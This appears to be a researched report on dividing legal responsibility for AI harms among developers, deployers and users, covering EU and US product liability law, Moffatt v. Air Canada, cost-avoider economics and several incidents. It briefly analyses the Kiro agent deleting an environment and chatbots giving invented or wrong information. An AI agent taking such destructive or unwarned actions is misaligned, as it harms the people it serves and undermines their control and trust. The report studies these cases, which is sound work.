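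EU countries have to write the directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. A directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until national law does, so a patient in a late country may have to sue under the old rules.

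The national laws will also differ in places. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the countries with draft or finished laws let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's draft does not. This defence should rarely matter for a wrong installation, because an ordinary test would easily reveal a mistaken unit or field.

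### Product liability in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of the law. Its *component parts doctrine* resembles the European defence. A company that sells a component is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm. If the component is sound, the company is liable only if it took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product, and the integration made that product defective and caused the harm. A developer that merely sells access to a general-purpose model therefore has a good defence against claims about a customer's bad installation, but it may not have one if its engineers spend three months at the customer's office helping with the installation.

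The doctrine came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued over her son's suicide after his conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let her proceed with claims that treated the Character.AI app as a product and Google as the maker of one of its components. The companies later agreed to settle, so the case didn't establish how far a model's developer is liable for another company's app. American courts have often treated software as a service or as information, to which strict product liability may not apply.

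A sound product can still be legally defective if it comes with inadequate instructions or warnings. Under the Restatement, they are inadequate if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe. The US Supreme Court applied a related rule in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a maritime case about equipment that manufacturers delivered to the Navy without the asbestos it needed to run. The Court held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires a part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to think the users will realise this. An AI system that can't work without a hospital's data feed is a little like that equipment, although a data feed, unlike asbestos, is dangerous only when somebody connects it wrongly.

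Manufacturers often reply that the customer misused or altered the product. In most states, this defense defeats a claim only if the misuse was unforeseeable, but foreseeable misuse may reduce the damages. In *Liriano v. Hobart*, a grocery store had removed the safety guard from its meat grinder, and a 17-year-old employee lost his hand and part of his arm. The alteration ruled out a claim that Hobart, the manufacturer, had designed the grinder badly. But New York's highest court held in 1998 that a manufacturer can still have a duty to warn about the danger of using a product after such a change. A jury had assigned 5% of the companies' responsibility to Hobart and 95% to the store.

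Whoever disabled the grinder's guard or Volvo's automatic braking did so on purpose, whereas a wrong data field is usually an accident, and one the developer can more easily foresee. That weakens the developer's defence of misuse, but it also gives the developer more to gain from a clear warning.

### State laws about AI

Congress has not passed a general law dividing duties between AI developers and deployers. Among the states, Colorado came closest. Its 2024 act required both to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. Developers had to document a system's intended uses and limitations, and deployers had to assess its impact and tell people when it helped make an important decision about them. The legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, Senate Bill 26-189, which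 takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care but still requires developers to inform deployers and deployers to inform the people affected.

Even the original act would have missed many wrong installations, because it was about discrimination. It would not have covered a unit error that gave every patient in a hospital the wrong score, unless the error harmed some groups more than others. A Texas law in force since January 2026 requires health-care providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment, but it doesn't require anyone to check the system's connections.

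### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date it was issued. The answer linked to the real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew and applied for the refund, but Air Canada refused.

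Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 he held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the right policy through the link, but Rivers saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

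The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which doesn't depend on whether software is a product. Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to 812.02. The decision doesn't bind other courts or settle whether the chatbot's developer shared the blame, because Moffatt sued only the airline. This kind of claim has an advantage for customers, because Moffatt didn't have to find out whether the error came from the model, its instructions or an outdated document.

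Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. For example, a developer can argue that the deployer installed the system incorrectly, or a deployer can argue that the developer's model was faulty.

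### A hospital that connects the wrong field

Suppose a private hospital buys a triage system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The system is a Class IIa medical device and complies with every rule that applies to it. It uses the patient's blood oxygen level as an input. The hospital's records have one field for the measured level and another for the target set by doctors, and the IT staff connect the system to the target field. The system therefore receives 96% for a woman whose real level is 84%. It ranks her as non-urgent, she waits three hours, and she suffers brain damage.

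| | In the EU | In the US |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers to the regulator? | The hospital, under Article 26, once it applies; the developer, under the device rules now and Article 13 later | Mainly the developer, to the FDA; the hospital must report serious injuries |
| Who answers to the patient? | The hospital, under national negligence law; the developer as well, if the system was defective | The hospital, for negligence; the developer as well, if its design or warnings were defective |

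In the EU, the regulator's case against the hospital depends on the instructions. If they specify "oxygen saturation measured on arrival", the hospital has clearly not followed them. If they specify only "oxygen saturation", the hospital can say it did. The regulator could reply that a target is not relevant input data for judging how ill somebody is, and could also ask the developer why its instructions were so vague. This assumes that Article 26 applies. It won't apply before August 2028, and even after that it won't cover a system that was already on the market by then unless the design has since changed significantly.

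American hospitals have no general federal duty like the one in Article 26. The FDA regulates the developer's design, labelling and reporting. If a device may have contributed to a serious injury or death, even through user error, the hospital must tell the manufacturer. It must also report deaths to the FDA. State health authorities can also investigate the hospital's standard of care.

The patient's simplest case is against the hospital, since its staff made the mistake and a single test patient would have exposed it. To win against the developer, she must also show that the product was defective. The vague instructions would help her in both places. Even if they had been precise, she could argue that confusing the two fields was foreseeable and that the system should have detected the error when every patient arrived with almost the same oxygen level. The developer would reply that it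 had told the hospital exactly which field to use. In the United States, it might add that the FDA's approval blocks her claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that argument for most claims about devices that had gone through the FDA's strictest review, but most AI devices reach the market by an easier route that usually doesn't block such claims.

The amount each defendant pays can differ between the EU and Texas even if the courts agree about the facts. Suppose the damages are 600,000 in the local currency, and both courts find the system defective and the hospital 90% responsible. Under the EU directive, the patient can collect all 600,000 from the developer, who can then try to recover 540,000 from the hospital under national law. In Texas, a defendant who is no more than 50% responsible generally pays only its own share, so the developer would owe 60,000.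 If the hospital cannot pay, the developer bears the loss in the EU, and the patient bears it in Texas.

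## Who should carry the responsibility

Who should pay for an accident and who should prevent the next one are related questions, because people who expect to pay for a mistake have a reason to prevent it. But the answers can differ. A hospital may be the only party able to spot a wrong data field, while the developer may be the only one with enough money to compensate the patient. A jury can divide the blame for an accident 95% to 5% without settling which of them should run a check before the next one.

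### Four positions

The case for holding the deployer responsible is that it controls the site. It can inspect the connections, run a test patient through the system and refuse to switch it on. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, makes a similar argument about securities law, saying that a brokerage using a generic AI model is far more likely than the developer to be better placed to prevent violations, partly because it has a compliance team. That reason does not apply to a clinic with three doctors, which has no such team.

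The *developer* knows more about the assumptions built into the system and chooses its default settings. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider points out that people make choices at every step of building AI, from selecting data to testing and tuning. An article in Lawfare argues that negligence law should examine the people who create and manage AI systems, because a focus on the technology lets engineers dissociate themselves from the harm. Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence liability for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on. These arguments concern unsafe AI in general, and they apply most strongly to wrong installations when the developer could have foreseen the mistake and made it harder to make.

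The *user* makes the final decision, often with information the system lacks. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) quotes a US aviation rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. American law on medical software also relies on the user. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), some decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves and don't rely primarily on them.

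Human review can change many results. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. But it was their job to review requests, and not everyone who receives an AI's output has that job.

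The fourth position is *shared responsibility* with assigned tasks. For example, the car industry's standard for parts developed out of context has the supplier write down its assumptions and whoever builds the vehicle check them. Mackenzie and colleagues likewise divided the work of keeping mammography settings compatible with AI among four kinds of organisation. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) treats a user's voluntary reliance on an agent separately from the liability of developers and deployers to outsiders, then turns to an overall framework. Sharing responsibility suits cases where nobody has all the relevant facts, but every task needs a named owner.

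### The cheapest precaution

Economists and legal scholars have two related tests for choosing among these positions. In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost of an accident on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The other test comes from a 1947 court case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was aboard. The judge, Learned Hand, wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

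B < P × L

Suppose a developer sells a system to 1,000 deployers. Each site has a 2% chance that a wrong unit will go unnoticed and cause a loss worth 400 hours of work, so the expected loss is 8 hours per site. A deployer can find the fault with a 10-hour check. The developer can build the same check into the product in 500 hours.

| Who checks | Hours spent | Expected loss prevented, in hours |
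|---|---|---|
| One deployer, at its own site | 10 | 8 |
| All 1,000 deployers | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| The developer, once for everyone | 500 | 8,000 |

Under Hand's formula, a deployer who skips the check isn't negligent, because the check takes 10 hours and the expected loss is only 8. A court that examined only the deployers would find no one at fault, although the developer could have prevented the losses with half an hour of work per site. If the expected loss were 20 hours per site, both the deployers and the developer would be negligent under Hand's formula, but the developer would still be responsible under Calabresi's comparison. With only 30 customers and an expected loss of 8 hours each, the total would be 240 hours, so neither the developer's 500 hours of work nor the deployers' 300 hours of checks would be worthwhile.

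Now suppose someone must check whether the phone number for alerts belongs to the person on duty. Only people at the site can know this, so the developer can't build in the answer, and the deployer's 10-hour check still takes more time than it saves. But the developer could spend 500 hours on a setup screen that sends a test alert and waits for the person on duty to reply, which cuts each deployer's work to one hour. The developer and deployers would together spend 1,500 hours to prevent 8,000 hours of losses. Once the screen exists, a deployer who skips the one-hour test is negligent. A developer who never builds the screen is also negligent, because it would save 7,000 hours after subtracting the deployers' time.

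This solution needs both parties, so a search for a single cheapest avoider would miss it. That is the best economic argument for shared responsibility, and it also shows how to divide the tasks, with the developer making the check easy and the site supplying the answer.

Good values for P and L are rarely available in real cases, and converting a patient's injury into hours of work involves a hidden moral judgement. Calabresi's test needs less information. If two precautions work equally well, one can compare 500 hours of work with 10,000 without knowing how often accidents happen.

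In theory, the parties could also bargain their way to the cheapest precaution. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* uses the example of steam trains that set fire to crops, where the cheapest remedy might be for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily. According to the Coase theorem, who is liable makes no difference to efficiency as long as the parties can bargain freely. But no single deployer would pay for 500 hours of the developer's work to save 10 of its own, and an injured patient takes no part in the negotiations.

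According to a comment in the discussion of *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, changing a design to prevent users' errors is often efficient, because one change saves all the users from having to be constantly careful. Designing against malicious users is harder because they react to each new defence. Most wrong installations are errors, so this argument favours giving the developer more of the work of preventing them.

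Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that Calabresi's test misleads courts when AI is involved, because the doctor or driver closest to the injury looks like the cheapest avoider but has little control over the system. Segal would put liability on whoever can best observe, evaluate and govern the risk at scale, judged partly by who controls the training data and the model's architecture. These two criteria would nearly always point to the developer, even when a technician had chosen the wrong field. Another of Segal's criteria, the ability to see risks across a whole population, is more useful here. If 1,000 hospitals each agreed to send the developer their average glucose reading, the developer would soon notice the one using the wrong unit.

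### Blame without control

When many people contribute to a harm, it can be difficult to hold any of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the *problem of many hands* in a 1996 article on accountability in computing. Her example was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. So many programmers, executives and others had worked on it that the responsibility of key individuals was hard to see.

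Sometimes the blame falls on one person who had little control. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall. The stall warning made recovery harder because it stopped when the aircraft's angle became extreme and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. American news reports focused more on the pilots than on the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

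Elish adds that, under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. In the formula K, S ⊢ R, the pilot's ability to take over is one of the assumptions in K. When that assumption is false, the autopilot has still met its specification, so the pilot appears to be the only part that failed.

Elish's concept of the "moral crumple zone" doesn't excuse every user. She writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable. The Air France pilots had enough time to recover, and the operator of Uber's test car in Tempe could have put down her phone.

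A common reply to Elish's argument is that people take less care if they know nobody will blame them. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, provide some support for this. In their theoretical model, making an AI system's operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. The best arrangement may also change as the technology improves.

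By that standard, it made sense to hold the Tempe operator responsible for watching the road, but not for failing to react to an alarm that came too late. An employer can apply the same distinction by disciplining staff who skip a required check, but not those who do it properly and still miss a fault.

### What a deployer can find out

It is unfair to blame a deployer for a bad choice if it had no way to learn enough to make a better one. Public information about medical AI is limited. Of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, 323 (46.7%) had summaries that didn't report a study design. The summaries of 660 (95.5%) gave no demographic data, so a hospital couldn't tell from them whether the people tested resembled its own patients. Only 43 summaries (6.2%) included a positive predictive value, so a hospital couldn't tell from the rest what share of the alerts had been correct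 in testing.

Newer devices are somewhat better documented. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found data on sex, race or ethnicity in 77 of 168 summaries (45.8%) for devices authorised in 2024. Evidence of benefit is still scarce. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. They conclude that hospitals can't independently judge whether a device improves care.

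These figures describe public documents, and a hospital may get more information from the seller. Missing information also excuses only some mistakes. A hospital that doesn't know who was in the developer's tests will struggle to predict whether a threshold suits its patients, but it can still discover that its glucose readings are in the wrong unit.

The United States is removing a rule that made some of this information available. Since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they offer and manage the tool's risks. The facts include the tool's intended use, the uses outside its scope and a description of its training data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). A new rule abolishes both duties. It takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

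In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC, the federal office in charge, proposed removing the AI disclosures and 34 of its 60 certification criteria. It ended up removing only 14 criteria but still dropped the disclosures. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely read the disclosures, that the work they required discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the expected savings from the whole rule, which don't show what the AI disclosures cost.

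Nonalgorithmic replies that the main readers were always the hospital committees that choose and monitor software, not clinicians on a night shift. It advises hospitals to demand the 31 facts in their contracts. A large hospital group can probably do that, but a small hospital may not have the bargaining power. Thousands of hospitals would also waste effort negotiating separately for a document that the developer needs to write only once.

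The FDA fills only part of the gap. Cooley reports that the agency's January 2026 guidance exempts more risk scores from its device rules than before, although software whose recommendations need an urgent response still counts as a device. The exempt software must still let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. For AI that does count as a device, the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* includes an example of a model card (a short summary of a model's purpose, data and performance), but its recommendations aren't binding.

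A deployer's share of the blame should depend on what it knew, what it could have found out with a reasonable test, and what it asked the developer. If the developer refused to answer, the deployer can still be at fault for installing the system, but the refusal shouldn't reduce the developer's share of the blame.

### Safe defaults and usage policies

A developer can guard against bad installations even without knowing the site, because it chooses the defaults. Suppose 1,000 customers install a product like Amazon's Rekognition, and 900 of them only sort photographs. If the default threshold were 99% instead of 80%, those 900 might each spend five minutes lowering it, for a total of 75 hours. One person wrongly jailed for a week loses more time. Developers should therefore have a duty to choose defaults whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice.

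Some settings, such as the unit in the glucose model, have no safe default. The developer could prevent that model from starting until someone confirmed the unit. Where a safe default does exist, a deployer that knowingly changed it would take on most of the responsibility for the result if the developer had explained the risk.

Developers of general-purpose models also assign duties through usage policies that their business customers have to accept. Anthropic's policy, as revised in 2025, requires businesses that use its models to give consumers advice in fields such as healthcare, law and finance to have a qualified professional review the advice and to tell customers that AI was involved. The developer can't perform either duty from a distance.

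OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude set out how the companies' models should behave. Both let a business adjust that behaviour within limits the developer sets, and both generally rank the business's instructions above the user's. If those instructions don't cover a question, the model should work out what the business would probably want. In effect, the developer is responsible for making the model follow reasonable instructions, and the business is responsible for supplying them, along with the right documents and tools. Under this division, if a city forgets to tell its chatbot about a limit, the city is responsible for the mistake. But if the chatbot invents a rule that isn't in any of its documents, the developer should share the blame.

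Writing a limit into a policy takes the developer almost no effort, so it is weak evidence of care if the developer could have built the same limit into the product. A policy is better evidence of care when it covers duties that only the customer can carry out, such as providing a qualified reviewer. Even then, a developer that never checks whether customers have a reviewer doesn't know whether the precaution exists.

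Contracts also leave out people who never signed them. A reader of the newsletter Hyperdimensional argues that the case for settling AI liability by contract misses the main question, which is what a negligent developer owes an injured third party. Two companies can use a usage policy to help divide a loss between themselves, but not to justify making a stranger bear it.

### Kiro, Kimi K2 and Kenwood High School

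The four positions give different verdicts on three of the disputed cases:

| | Kiro | Kimi K2 on vLLM | Kenwood High School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The AWS staff who configured the role | Any host that offered the model without comparing it with Moonshot's service | The school system, for its alert procedure |
| Developer | The makers of Kiro, if it deleted the environment without a clear warning | Moonshot, for the way its code accepted the argument | Omnilert, for a cancellation that was easy to miss |
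| User | The engineer | Nobody, since users couldn't see the template | The principal |
| Shared | All three, with a second person approving deletions | Moonshot, vLLM and the host | Omnilert, the school system and the police |

Amazon built the Kiro agent, set the permissions and employed the engineer, so it is responsible whichever of them was at fault. Where the fault is placed therefore affects what gets fixed more than who pays. Amazon blamed "user error", but one of its remedies was mandatory peer review, which changes the deployer's procedures. If the engineer alone had been at fault, retraining might have been enough. The label would matter much more for an outside company using Kiro, because "user error" would leave that customer with the loss. Only the customer can know whether an environment is disposable, so it should be responsible for determining that. Amazon should be responsible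 for making Kiro list what it is about to delete, because it could do so for every user.

Kimi K2 is the hardest case for the deployer position. Every host would have had to repeat a difficult investigation, whereas either Moonshot or vLLM could fix the dropped argument once for everyone. Calabresi's test clearly favours a central repair but doesn't settle which of the two should make it. vLLM doesn't fit neatly into the first three positions, because its contributors neither built the model nor deployed it. A sensible division would have vLLM warn installers when it drops an argument, Moonshot publish a conformance test, and each host run the test. The missing Enforcer is a simpler case, because Moonshot knew that its own service used this component and so should have told anyone who might compare their results with its perfect score.

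The positions differ most on Kenwood High School, where police pointed guns at a teenager. Under the user position, the principal is to blame for passing on a cancelled alert. This argument has some merit, but the text messages made the cancellation easy to miss, so putting all the blame on the principal would create a moral crumple zone.

The school system could have cut the number of recipients at almost no cost, and only it could decide who needed the alerts. Omnilert could have made cancellations impossible to miss for all its customers at once. The police could have checked the alert's status with their own representative before sending officers. Each precaution was cheap and might have prevented the confrontation, so under the economic test all three organisations should have acted.

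If Taki Allen's claims succeed, it would be fairer to let him recover the full amount from any organisation found at fault, and leave the organisations to divide the cost among themselves. He had no contract with Omnilert and no way of knowing which check had failed.
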